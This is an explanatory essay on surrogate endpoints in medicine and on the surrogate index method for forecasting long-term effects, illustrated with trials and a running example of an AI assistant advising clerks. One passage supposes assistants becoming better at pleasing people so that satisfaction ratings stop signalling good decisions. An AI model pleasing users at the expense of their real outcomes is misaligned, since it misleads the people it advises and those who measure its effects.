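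Torcetrapib also had effects unrelated to cholesterol. It raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Barter and colleagues suspected that such off-target effects caused the harm, but they could not rule out the cholesterol mechanism itself. Unlike in CAST, one early measurement, blood pressure, correctly pointed toward harm, while the cholesterol readings had made the drug look promising.

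Rader, commenting on the trial, noted that among patients taking torcetrapib, those whose HDL rose more had fewer cardiovascular events. An analyst who looked only at the treated group would therefore have found encouraging evidence for a drug that increased deaths. Torcetrapib also lowered LDL by a quarter, and statins had made LDL one of medicine's more trusted surrogates. A surrogate's good record with earlier drugs offers little protection when a new drug has side effects that the earlier ones lacked.

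The failure of intensive glucose lowering is harder to attribute to any one drug. The ACCORD trial compared two targets for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, in 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. The intensive group aimed for a level below 6.0%, and the standard group aimed for 7.0% to 7.9%. After about three and a half years, 257 people in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths totaled 352 with intensive treatment and 371 with standard treatment, a difference that chance could explain. According to MDedge, neither dangerously low blood sugar nor any particular medicine clearly accounted for the extra deaths.

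How well blood sugar works as a surrogate depends on which outcome it stands in for. In an earlier trial of 1,441 people with diabetes, which DeMets also summarises, tight control reduced visual impairment over an average of six years. Early in that trial, tiny swellings in the eye's blood vessels, a possible surrogate for sight, were trending the wrong way. Anyone who had relied on them would have rejected a treatment that protected people's sight. The length of follow-up also matters. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* found no overall difference in deaths between ACCORD's two groups after about nine years, although cardiovascular deaths were still somewhat more common in the intensive group.

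Sodium fluoride shows another way a surrogate can fail. It stimulates bone growth, and denser bones normally break less often. In a trial of 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis, it raised bone density by 35% in the spine and 12% at the top of the thigh bone. Yet DeMets reports 72 fractures outside the spine with fluoride and 24 with placebo, and no reduction in spinal fractures. The simplest explanation is that bone built under fluoride is weaker than ordinary bone of the same density. If so, density was no longer a reliable measure of strength in treated women, and older data linking density to fractures could not have predicted the result.

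### How HIV viral load earned its reputation

HIV researchers had two candidate surrogates. The first, the count of immune cells called CD4 cells, was the basis for early drug approvals, but it gave mixed results. A later trial compared the drugs didanosine and zalcitabine in 467 patients who could not tolerate AZT. At two months, the didanosine group was ahead by 20 CD4 cells, but 100 patients on didanosine died, compared with 88 on zalcitabine. DeMets lists the trial among the cautionary cases. The difference in deaths may be due to chance, but the CD4 counts did not indicate that zalcitabine might be at least as good.

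Viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood, was a better-justified surrogate than extra heartbeats. The virus causes the disease, so a drug that stops it replicating acts on the cause, whereas extra heartbeats might have been only a symptom. *Salvage Studies 4.0*, by Murray, who worked at the FDA, reviews the evidence that persuaded the agency. Patients did better the further their viral load fell and the longer it stayed down. Compared with patients whose virus did not respond, those with a response lasting under 30 days had about 0.7 times the risk of disease progression, and those with a response of more than 142 days had about 0.3 times the risk.

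That comparison has an obvious weakness, because patients who take their pills reliably may have lower viral loads and also look after themselves better in other ways. A patient who falls ill early also has no time to show a long response. Comparing treatments gives more convincing evidence. Across 16 randomised trials of early HIV drugs, treatments that reduced viral load more also tended to be better at preventing AIDS and death. The match was imperfect, because two pairs of treatments could differ by similar amounts in viral load and CD4 count but by different amounts in disease progression. In an analysis of both markers together, only the CD4 count remained a significant predictor of which treatment did better.

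Until 1997, HIV drugs had to delay illness or death to win full approval (Levin 1997). That July, the FDA asked its advisers whether a reduction in viral load could be enough, and afterwards the agency treated viral load as validated, according to Murray. There was still the question of whether viral load would predict illness in people taking new drugs, since bone density had failed to predict fractures reliably in people taking fluoride. In the EuroSIDA study of 6,814 patients, viral load and CD4 count predicted progression whichever drugs people took, according to aidsmap's *CD4 cell count and viral load accurately predict risk of disease progression*.

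Murray reports that 13 drugs had won accelerated approval since 1996 on their viral-load results at 24 weeks, and that all 13 still worked well enough at 48 weeks to gain full approval. The 48-week test also measured viral load, so these results show that the effect lasted, but not that patients lived longer. By then, a trial counting deaths had become very difficult. Combination therapy had made AIDS much rarer, so such a trial would have needed a huge number of patients, and patients refused to stay on an assigned treatment once their virus rebounded. Researchers who want to check a surrogate against outcomes may have to do it before people start acting on the surrogate.

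Even viral load misses some harms. Gilbert, DeGruttola and colleagues (2001), in *Virologic and regimen termination surrogate end points in AIDS clinical trials*, point out that it does not always reflect toxic effects, or the drug resistance that limits a patient's future treatment options. They suggest a combined endpoint that also counts patients who have to abandon their treatment. Satisfaction with advice has a similar gap, since a clerk can be pleased with a decision that has ruled out all other options.

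Blood pressure is a trusted surrogate for a wider range of treatments. NIH's Lauer notes that many drugs that lower it also lower the risk of stroke, heart attack or early death. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* also describes it as well established, but describes HbA1c and bone density as doubtful. Establishing blood pressure's credibility took outcome trials of many drugs.

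### How often do later trials confirm the surrogate?

Famous failures are weak evidence of how often surrogates mislead, because people remember them for being dramatic. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes* (Ciani, Buyse and colleagues, 2013) provides more systematic evidence from randomised trials published in six leading medical journals in 2005 and 2006. It matched 84 trials that used a surrogate as their main measure with 101 that used an outcome patients care about. Treatments showed a benefit in 62% of the surrogate trials and 37% of the others. On average, they cut the odds of a bad result by about half in the surrogate trials and by about a quarter in the others.

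This does not mean that surrogates exaggerate by a factor of two, because the trials in each group tested different treatments, and a drug may lower blood pressure in nearly everyone while preventing a stroke in only a few. The surrogate trials were also half the size (a median of 371 patients, against 741) and more often ran at a single hospital, where effects tend to look larger. When Ciani and colleagues adjusted for whether a trial ran at a single hospital, the gap shrank and could have been due to chance. They also regarded complete failures, in which a surrogate indicates a benefit that does not exist, as "relatively rare".

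A better test compares the same drug's surrogate result with its later outcome result, but there is little data. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* attempted this for drugs that the FDA had approved on surrogates. Effects were larger in the original trials than in later trials with patient-relevant outcomes, but the comparison included only three such later trials.

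Many more cases come from cancer drugs that received accelerated approval. The surrogate is usually response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink. If the confirmatory trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. Three recent analyses tally the outcomes of these approvals, counting each use of a drug against a particular cancer separately: *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024), *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), and *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025).

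| Analysis | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Still pending | Benefit shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46, from 2013–2017 | 29 | 10 | 7 | 20 (longer life or better quality of life) |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166, from 1992–2022 | 102 | 30 | 34 | 34 of the 102 converted (longer life) |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, from 2012–2020 | 51 | 16 | 23 | 27 (longer life) |

Conversion is a poor measure of confirmation. Liu and colleagues examined the basis for 48 conversions and found that only 19 were based on longer survival. Another 21 were based on progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies, which is itself a surrogate for living longer. Seven were based on tumour response, and the FDA granted the last one despite a negative confirmatory trial.

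But some drugs without a demonstrated survival benefit may still lengthen life. In Naci and colleagues' sample, trials showed longer survival for 27 approvals and no such benefit for 30, and the effect on survival is unknown for the other 33. Among the 57 approvals with a known result, improvement on the surrogate was followed by longer survival a little under half the time. The unknown cases could move that figure either way, but Tibau and colleagues' results give some reason to expect them to lower it, because drugs that lengthened life took a median of 2.15 years to convert, compared with 3.70 for the rest. A survival trial can also miss a real benefit if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their tumours grow.

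### The argument over accelerated approval

Supporters of accelerated approval can point to people it has kept alive. Tibau and colleagues estimate that it speeds up the approval of important drugs by about three years. One early success was imatinib, which greatly improved the outlook for people with chronic myeloid leukaemia. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave Americans on Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65, an extra 76,164 years of life between 2012 and 2022. Three approvals, all for melanoma or lung cancer, produced 68% of that gain. Requiring survival data before every approval would have delayed those three as well as the failures.

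Surrogates also make trials smaller. Half of the trials behind the approvals that Tibau and colleagues studied had 143 patients or fewer. For chronic diseases, Ciani and colleagues found that surrogate trials had a median follow-up of 255 days, compared with 730 days for outcome trials. When a disease has few patients or a company has little money, the choice may be between a surrogate trial and no trial.

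Critics of early access can cite the same analysis. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access cost Medicare an additional $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained, compared with the $100,000 to $150,000 that American assessors usually consider good value. Slightly more patients received drugs for uses with no survival benefit (86,085) than for uses with one (80,885), and the model estimated a loss of life for four of the 90 approvals. These figures are rough because the model counted no gain where survival data did not exist and left out quality of life.

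Naci and colleagues also identify a problem that would remain even if surrogates were right more often. A drug that works tends to pass its confirmatory trial quickly, so few patients gain from having had it early. A drug that doesn't work can go unresolved for years while patients take it. Breast cancer approvals took an average of 16.3 months to settle when the drug improved survival and 36.4 months when it didn't. More than 31,000 Medicare patients got early access to breast cancer drugs and together gained only 1,648 years of life.

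Much of the dispute therefore depends on how soon confirmatory trials produce results, which regulators can influence. Approvals whose confirmatory trial was already under way converted to regular approval after a median of 2.78 years, compared with 5.59 years for the rest. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that trials start before approval or soon after. An FDA spokesperson quoted by Medical Xpress (2024) said the changes also let the agency withdraw drugs more quickly. The time from approval to withdrawal had already fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024).

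The case for early access is strongest for a dying patient with no other treatment. It is weaker for the clerk deciding whether to resign, who could ask last year's assistant or a friend instead. The pathway also depends on a confirmatory trial that someone must run, but no one is required to find out what happened to the clerk.

NIH's Lauer would prefer to make outcome trials cheaper by running them through large databases that already record what happens to patients. That would reduce the need for surrogates, but it would not shorten the wait for results.

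## How does a surrogate index estimate a long-term effect?

Large databases of what happened to people can make outcome trials cheaper. They can also show how early measurements relate to late ones, so that a researcher with only the early results of a new experiment can forecast the late ones. Like doctors, economists want such forecasts because long-term results can arrive too late to inform decisions. The funder of a training scheme or smaller school classes, for example, may have to decide decades before the effect on earnings is known. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for making these forecasts. A surrogate index is the long-term outcome predicted from several early measurements, using data that contain both.

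### Two datasets and three assumptions

A surrogate index combines a new experiment with older data. Suppose a company gives a new AI assistant to a random half of a group of clerks who are thinking of resigning. After six months, the company knows who had the assistant and how all the clerks are doing, but not how they will be doing after five years. An older survey tracked other clerks for five years and recorded their early and late circumstances, but it has no information about the treatment.

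| | Background facts | Treatment | Early measurements | Long-term outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missing |
| Older data | Yes | Missing | Yes | Yes |

Background facts are things like age, schooling and past earnings, which the treatment cannot have changed. No person's record contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome, so Athey and colleagues need three assumptions to connect them:

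- Unconfounded assignment: within the experiment, among people with the same background, getting the treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Surrogacy: among participants with the same background and early measurements, treated and untreated people have the same long-term outcomes on average. This is the Prentice criterion, applied to a whole set of measurements at once.
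- Comparability: people with the same background and early measurements have the same long-term outcomes in the older data as in the experiment.

Strictly, surrogacy and comparability concern the whole distribution of outcomes, but only the averages matter for an average treatment effect. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) treats both as claims that the relationship between early and late outcomes stays fixed. Surrogacy means the relationship is the same for treated and untreated people, and comparability means it is the same in both datasets.

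Athey and colleagues believe they were the first to state comparability formally. Medical researchers usually worked with a single trial and took the link between surrogate and outcome as known, so they assumed comparability without saying so. In the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, the economist David McKenzie gives an example where comparability is doubtful. A researcher might measure the early effects of job training in Guatemala, then use social security records from Mexico to learn how early employment relates to later employment. For the clerks, the older survey may come from the same country, but the job market may have changed greatly since then.

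The older data must also include people with the same combinations of background and early measurements as the people in the experiment. Researchers can check this in advance. If the assistant leads many clerks to start their own businesses, but hardly anyone in the older survey did so, the survey provides little basis for predicting how those clerks will fare.

### From early measurements to a forecast

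The calculation has three steps:

1. In the older data, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the background facts and early measurements.
2. Apply the model to everyone in the experiment, which gives each person a predicted long-term outcome. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the untreated group from the average prediction in the treated group.

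To see why this works, leave the background facts aside and write the treated group's average outcome as a sum over early records:

average outcome if treated = sum over all records s of (average outcome of treated people with record s) × (share of treated people with record s)

The researcher knows from the experiment what share of each group has each record s, but not the long-term outcomes. Under surrogacy, treated people with record s have the same average outcome as all participants with that record. Under comparability, this average is also the same as that of people with record s in the older data, which the researcher has. Weighting the averages from the older data by the treated group's shares gives that group's average outcome, and the same steps give the untreated group's. Because assignment was random, the difference between the two averages is the effect of the treatment.

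If the model is a linear regression, the whole procedure reduces to multiplying and adding:

forecast effect = (effect on surrogate 1 × coefficient 1) + (effect on surrogate 2 × coefficient 2) + …

The effects come from the experiment and the coefficients from the older data. The combined forecast of −0.1 for the invented assistant that displaced conversations with friends was calculated this way.

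The coefficients also weight each early result by how much it helped to predict the long-term outcome in the older data. By contrast, according to Athey and colleagues, researchers often play down early outcomes that are not statistically significant and then judge the importance of the rest informally.

Using several measurements makes surrogacy more plausible, because a treatment may work through several channels. Schooling may raise wages through mathematics, language and social skills, and an index built on mathematics scores alone would miss the rest. A second measurement can also reveal that a treatment inflates the first, as in Athey and colleagues' example of clickbait. If past advertisements were informative, clicks in the older data were correlated with purchases, but a misleading advertisement gets clicks without creating any interest in the product. Adding the time people spent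 on the seller's website reduces the error, since people who clicked by mistake soon leave. For the clerk, a thumbs up could mislead in the same way as a click, and the index could add whether the clerk applied for any jobs that month.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) separates two requirements within surrogacy. The treatment must affect late outcomes only through the early ones, and nothing unrecorded, such as temperament, may influence both early and late outcomes. Measuring more early outcomes makes the first requirement easier to defend but helps less with the second.

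### The California job-training test

Athey and colleagues tried the method on an experiment whose long-term result they already knew. In the 1980s, California ran a programme called Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) to help welfare recipients find work, and the research organisation MDRC tested it in a randomised trial. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were in the programme group and 1,040 in the control group. Only 22% had a job in the quarter before assignment, according to an earlier working paper by Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), also titled *The Surrogate Index*. Over the next nine years (36 quarters), the programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2) and quarterly earnings by an average of $249.

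The researchers then deliberately left out part of the data. For Riverside, they used the treatment assignments and the data from the early quarters, but not the long-term outcome. For 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, they used the data from the early quarters and the long-term outcome, but not the treatment assignments. They predicted nine-year employment from people's background and their early employment, earnings and welfare receipt, and repeated this with different numbers of early quarters. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue for the full nine years.

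| Quarters of data | Naive estimate | Surrogate index | Standard error of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 0.9 |

(All figures are percentage points of employment, and the experiment's own result is 6.4.)

At six quarters, the naive estimate of 11.7 points is almost twice the true effect because the programme's effect faded. The effect averaged 11.7 points over the first six quarters and 6.4 over all 36, so it averaged about 5.3 over the other 30. By the same arithmetic, it was about 2 points in the last three years. Riverside's programme urged people to take any job they could find, and many in the control group presumably found work later on their own.

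The index does better because the older data show how well early employment predicts the long-term outcome. In the other three counties, some people who worked in the first six quarters later stopped, and the regression weighted each early quarter of work accordingly. The index estimated an effect of 6.1 points on employment and $239 on earnings, compared with a true earnings effect of $249. For this to work, jobs that people found because of the programme had to last about as long as jobs that similar people found without it.

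With one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 because most of the effect had not happened yet. By the naive figures, the programme raised employment by 4.9 points in the first quarter and by about 12.5 in the second. In March, someone whom the programme would place in a job in April looked the same as someone who would stay unemployed, so the index gave both the same prediction. The naive estimate of 4.9 was closer to the truth at that stage, but only by luck, because the effect was still rising towards a peak well above its long-term average. A company that measured the clerks' progress one week after the advice would have the same problem.

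When the index uses all 36 quarters, nothing is left to predict, so it should reproduce the experiment's 6.4, but the table shows 5.8. Differences of a few tenths of a point between estimates therefore mean little here.

The test was also easier than a real application, partly because nine-year average employment includes the first six quarters, so the early data already contained one-sixth of the outcome. Those quarters contribute about 2 of the 6.4 points (11.7 × 6 ÷ 36), and the index had to forecast only the rest. Life satisfaction at five years doesn't overlap with satisfaction at one month in this way.

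The other advantage was timing. MDRC ran the trials in all the counties in the late 1980s, so when Riverside's sixth quarter ended, nobody had nine years of data from Los Angeles either. An analyst at the time would have needed data from an earlier group of welfare recipients, who had looked for work in a different economy. The exercise shows that six quarters of data were enough for a good forecast, provided an analyst already had suitable older records.

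### Checking the assumptions with the hidden data

The researchers could test surrogacy and comparability directly using the data they had set aside. To test surrogacy, they checked whether Riverside residents in the programme did better over nine years than residents outside it with the same background and early record. To test comparability, they checked whether people in Riverside did better or worse than people elsewhere with the same background and early record. If the assumptions held, both differences would be zero.

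| Quarters of data | Programme group minus control group | Riverside minus other counties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 (1.0) | 0.8 (0.5) |
| 2 | 3.4 (0.9) | −0.4 (0.4) |
| 3 | 2.4 (0.9) | −0.6 (0.4) |
| 4 | 1.8 (0.9) | −0.7 (0.4) |
| 6 | 0.4 (0.8) | −1.1 (0.4) |
| 12 | −0.4 (0.6) | −1.5 (0.3) |
| 24 | −0.5 (0.3) | −0.5 (0.1) |

(Differences in nine-year employment, read as percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.)

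Surrogacy clearly fails for the first three quarters and is borderline at the fourth. These failures account for almost all of the index's error. With one quarter of data, the index estimates an effect of 1.1 and misses 5.2, for a sum of 6.3. The sum is 6.7 with two quarters and 6.5 with six. With six quarters, the estimated missed effect is 0.4, but its standard error is 0.8, so the data are compatible with a missed effect of up to about 2 points, nearly a third of the total. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) reused the California data to estimate effects for different kinds of people, and its errors also shrank as the number of quarters rose from 2 to 12.

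Comparability shows the opposite pattern, looking acceptable at first and failing later. From the fifth quarter onwards, Riverside residents did worse than people elsewhere with the same record, and at twelve quarters the difference is five times its standard error. According to the working paper, the Riverside group was 52% white and 16% black, compared with 31% and 34% elsewhere, and fewer of them had been receiving welfare a year earlier (63% against 75%). The analysis adjusted for these differences, but local job markets may also have differed, and the individual records did not include them.

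The forecast could be so good even though comparability was false because it is a difference between two groups' averages. If everyone in Riverside ends up 1.1 points below the prediction, whether or not they were in the programme, subtracting one average from the other removes the error. In the formula that Athey and colleagues derive for the bias, a difference between the datasets distorts the forecast only if it varies with the early measurements that the treatment changed. For example, the forecast would have been too high if an early job led to less later work in Riverside than in Los Angeles. The test measured only the average difference between the counties, so it shows that the assumption is false but not how much, if at all, that distorted the forecast.

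Likewise, a comparison of two assistants' advice is still valid if clerks today are all half a point less satisfied than clerks in the older survey were, but not if satisfaction at one month has become a weaker sign of a good decision, perhaps because assistants have become better at pleasing people.

### How wrong could the forecast be?

Athey and colleagues also calculated the range of possible effects without each assumption. An employment rate must lie between 0% and 100%, which limits how much the treatment could have done by routes that the early measurements missed. With six quarters of data, the true effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points without surrogacy, and from −7.6 to +19.4 with surrogacy but without comparability. Both ranges include zero, so if either assumption is dropped, the six-quarter data cannot show that the programme helped. For an outcome with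 no upper or lower limit, dropping either assumption would mean that the data could not rule out any effect.

These ranges allow for extreme cases, such as a programme that ruins the prospects of everyone whose early record it improved. A researcher willing to rule such cases out can get a narrower range. Suppose that, among people with the same background and early record, the treatment changes the long-term outcome by at most c. Then

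true effect = forecast ± c × k

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher can calculate from the experiment. It is close to 1 when early records reveal little about who was treated. If the missed effect is at most 2 points, the six-quarter forecast of 6.1 becomes a range of 4.1 to 8.1 at the widest. But the two datasets contain no information about c, so the researcher has to argue for a value from other evidence.

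Violations of comparability matter more when the treatment has a large effect on the early measurements, because the forecast then relies more heavily on the link between early and late outcomes estimated from older data. That is why the range of estimates without assuming comparability is so wide in Riverside, where the early effects were strong. The forecast for an AI assistant that caused a large increase in satisfaction would also rely heavily on the older data.

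If the assumptions fail, the calculation still estimates the treatment's effect on a weighted combination of early outcomes. A company could honestly report that as an early result, but it would be wrong to call it the effect on people's lives five years later.

### Why the standard error shrinks

The forecast from six quarters was, surprisingly, more precise than the estimate from the nine-year experiment. Its standard error was 0.6 points, half that of the experiment, though the paper's abstract gives a smaller reduction of 35%.

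The reason is that nine years of employment depend on many things besides a training programme. Take two people with identical records after six quarters, one of whom later falls ill while the other's employer expands. Their actual outcomes differ widely, and such differences make the averages of the two groups noisier. The surrogate index gives both people the same prediction, so later luck never enters the calculation. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) explains the gain in the same way: when surrogacy holds, the index discards variation that is irrelevant to the treatment's effect. Athey and colleagues calculate that with six quarters of Riverside data, knowing that surrogacy holds would cut the standard error to a third of what it would otherwise be. (They had to correct some of their earlier precision formulas after Chen and Ritzwoller (2022), in *Semiparametric Estimation of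 Long-Term Treatment Effects*, found a mistake.)

When surrogacy fails, the index discards part of the effect. The one-quarter forecast had a standard error of only 0.3, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.7 points, far below the true 6.4. It was among the most precise estimates in the table and the furthest below the truth. As more quarters went into the index, the forecast improved but its standard error rose. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary across new samples of people, so it doesn't capture an error in the assumptions, which would be the same in every sample.

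Athey and colleagues also offer a method that skips the prediction step. It reweights people in the older data so that their early records resemble those of the treated group, and then those of the untreated group. With six quarters, this gave 6.3 points, and a combination of the two methods gave 6.5. But all three calculations estimate the same quantity whether or not the assumptions are true, so they would agree even if the answer were wrong.

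### Why the two datasets cannot test the assumptions

The tests in Riverside used long-term outcomes from the experiment itself, which a surrogate index is supposed to make unnecessary. A researcher with only the older data and short-term results from the new experiment cannot run these tests. Athey and colleagues prove the stronger result that unconfounded assignment, surrogacy and comparability together have no testable implications in such data.

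The proof fills in the missing outcome for each person in the experiment by copying it from someone in the older data with the same background and early record. The copying ignores who was treated, so the completed data satisfy surrogacy and comparability, and they agree with everything observed. This works for any two datasets, as long as the older data include suitable people to copy from, so no pattern in the data could be evidence against the assumptions. But the researcher could also subtract 0.3 points from every treated person's copied outcome, as if the assistant had displaced their friends, and the result would fit the observed data equally well.

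*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) makes the same point about online experiments, and adds that treatments often affect outcomes in ways that bypass the surrogate. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that many specialists from online platforms doubted that the assumptions held for their own products.

After a year, the company could partly test the index by using data from the clerks' first three months to forecast their situation at that point, then comparing the forecast with what happened. McKenzie reports that in California an index built from six quarters of data also tracked the programme's effects two, three and four years after assignment. Accurate forecasts at these intermediate points make the longer forecast more believable, but they cannot reveal an effect that begins after the last check.

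McKenzie also describes a case in which surrogacy would fail despite excellent early data. A wage subsidy in Jordan might raise employment among young women at 23 and 24. Social security records would probably show that women who work at those ages tend to be working at 30, so the forecast would be a lasting gain. But suppose some women always work, some never do, and some work only while the subsidy lasts. The subsidy changes only the last group's behaviour, while the records mostly reflect the difference between women who always work and women who never do. McKenzie would trust an index more if it included data from after the subsidy ended, along with wages, hours and attitudes to future work. A company could likewise check on clerks after they stop consulting the assistant.

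### Relaxing the assumptions

Some newer work tries to deal with hidden common causes. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) tested their method on data from a large randomised trial of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They randomly split the participants into two halves, hid the long-term outcome in one half and the treatment in the other, and tried to recover the programme's effect on weekly earnings in the fourth year. The random split made the halves comparable, so any large error would have to come from a failure of surrogacy.

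The true effect of Job Corps was $15.30 a week, but a standard surrogate index built on earnings and employment in the second and third years gave an estimate of $7.05. Hung and Chen suspect that unmeasured ability caused the underestimate. Trainees give up earnings while they study, so a low early income can mean either that someone has poor prospects or that they are investing in better ones. A standard index produces the same low forecast in both cases. Riverside's programme had less of this problem because it pushed people into work at once. Following advice can easily involve the same early loss of income as Job Corps, since a clerk who resigns to retrain as a nurse will look worse off than a colleague who stayed, perhaps for years.

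Their correction needs two more measurements related to the hidden trait. The first must reflect the trait without responding to the treatment or the early outcomes. Hung and Chen used whether the person held a GED, an American certificate equivalent to finishing high school. The second must be connected with later earnings only through the trait and the facts already in the model. They used whether English was the person's first language. Each is a poor measure of ability by itself, and adding both to the ordinary index as background facts raised the estimate only to $7.30. The new method uses the relationship between the two to work out how much of the trait the poor measure misses and corrects the prediction accordingly, which gave an estimate of $16.43.

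That is much closer to the truth, but the standard error was $7.92, compared with $3.70 for the standard index and $5.49 for the experiment. Removing an assumption therefore made the estimate less precise than the experiment's. The choice of measurements is also debatable, because speaking English as a first language could raise someone's earnings directly. And the method still assumes that the treatment has no direct effect, so it could not detect the harm from displaced friendships unless someone had measured those friendships.

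Athey, Chetty and Imbens (2025), in *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator*, use a different method, which requires the older data to include the treatment, though it need not be assigned at random. They studied whether smaller classes in third grade help pupils finish high school. In ordinary school records, small classes had the opposite association with test scores to the one found in a randomised experiment in Tennessee, presumably because schools do not assign pupils to classes by chance. The gap between the two results measures the bias in the school records. They used this gap to correct the records and estimated that cutting class sizes by 25% raises the graduation rate by 0.7 percentage points.

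This method works even if class size affects graduation in ways that test scores don't capture, because the school records include both class size and graduation. It does assume that the same hidden factors influence both test scores and graduation. It also needs people who received the treatment long enough ago for their outcomes to be known. This is possible for small classes, which have existed for generations, but not for an AI assistant released this year. The method might one day help estimate the effect of consulting an AI assistant compared with not consulting one, but a company choosing between two new models would have no long-term records of their use to correct.

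### A library of indices

Athey and colleagues accept that critics can question surrogacy in any single application, so they propose a public library of surrogate indices, in which the California result would be one entry. Researchers who have finished a long experiment would report the smallest set of early measurements that reproduced its long-term effect. If an index built from six quarters of employment and earnings reproduced the nine-year effects of many training programmes, someone evaluating a new programme could use it with some confidence.

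*Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out that an index that forecasts accurately in one study may fail in the next, so one entry in the library is not enough. It regards the library as a proposal to measure trial-level association, with the surrogate index in place of a single surrogate. Researchers have begun to collect such evidence elsewhere, for instance in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), which used experiments at Netflix.

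A library would be most useful where new treatments resemble old ones. For example, training programmes from different decades all try to get people into work, and governments record employment in much the same way. An entry for career advice would need an experiment that varied the advice at random, recorded the early measurements and then followed people for years. Levitt's coin-toss experiment randomised the advice and recorded early measurements, but its surveys stopped after six months.

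## How well have short-term results predicted later ones outside medicine?

The California job-training forecast was accurate, but it covered only one programme. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tests the surrogate index, Athey and colleagues' method of predicting a late outcome from several early ones, more broadly. It applies the method to nine randomised trials with known long-term results, all in poorer countries.

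### Nine development trials

The trials lasted between 5 and 20 years. The programmes included cash payments to families in Colombia and Mexico, business grants in Sri Lanka and Uganda, deworming pills in Kenya and psychotherapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan. Every trial had at least three rounds of follow-up surveys. Bernard and colleagues hid a later round, forecast it from the earlier ones, and compared the forecast with the trial's own result.

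The predictive model was fitted to each trial's control group, so the "older data" came from the same places and years as the experiment. This made comparability about as safe an assumption as it can be, so any large error would suggest that surrogacy had failed.

The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations of the outcome, and the index's forecasts were too low by an average of 0.05 to 0.07, depending on the method, which is about half of the effect or more. The shortfall was greater for larger effects. On average, a true effect of 0.3 would have produced a forecast of only about 0.09.

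Bernard and colleagues looked for anything that made the error smaller.

| Comparison | Average error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of early measurements | One: −0.059 | All available: −0.049 |
| Background facts, such as family wealth | Left out: −0.050 | Included: −0.064 |
| Type of programme | Simple: −0.016 | Complex: −0.093 |

(Errors are in standard deviations of the long-term outcome.)

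Using every early measurement instead of the single best one improved the forecasts only slightly. Adding background facts made them worse, even though it should have helped by accounting for common causes. Bernard and colleagues suspect that two errors had been partly cancelling out. In Colombia, for example, wealthier children are more likely both to stay in school and to go to university. Ignoring wealth therefore exaggerates how much staying in school matters, which would have offset some of the shortfall. They advise against relying on errors to cancel in this way.

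The index predicted later results much better for simple programmes, such as a cash payment, than for complex ones, such as a course of psychotherapy. A simple programme may work through fewer channels, so a survey is more likely to cover them all. But there were only 16 treatments to compare, the difference could be due to chance, and it disappeared within the two trials that tested both types.

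The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92, but the index estimated treatment effects no more accurately where the correlation was high. A model can predict people's later incomes well from things the programme never changed and still be wrong about the programme's effect.

The most plausible reason for the shortfall is that some channels weren't measured. Deworming might raise adult income through schooling, which the surveys recorded, and through social skills, which they didn't, so an index would count only the effect through schooling. Forecasts come out too low when the unmeasured channels work in the same direction as the measured ones. The forecast for the invented assistant that displaced conversations with friends was too high because the unmeasured channel was harmful.

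Bernard and colleagues also attribute the error partly to the model pulling its predictions towards the average. This explanation is less convincing. Predictions are closer to the average than actual outcomes because they leave out later luck, which does not bias the estimated effect if surrogacy holds. Ordinary regression, which is not designed to shrink its estimates, also had about the same error as the more elaborate methods.

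A single forecast is not a reliable lower bound on a programme's benefit, although Bernard and colleagues suggest using the forecasts that way. The errors averaged −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If they followed a bell curve, nearly three in ten forecasts would be too high. Shrinkage towards zero would also make a harmful programme look less harmful than it is.

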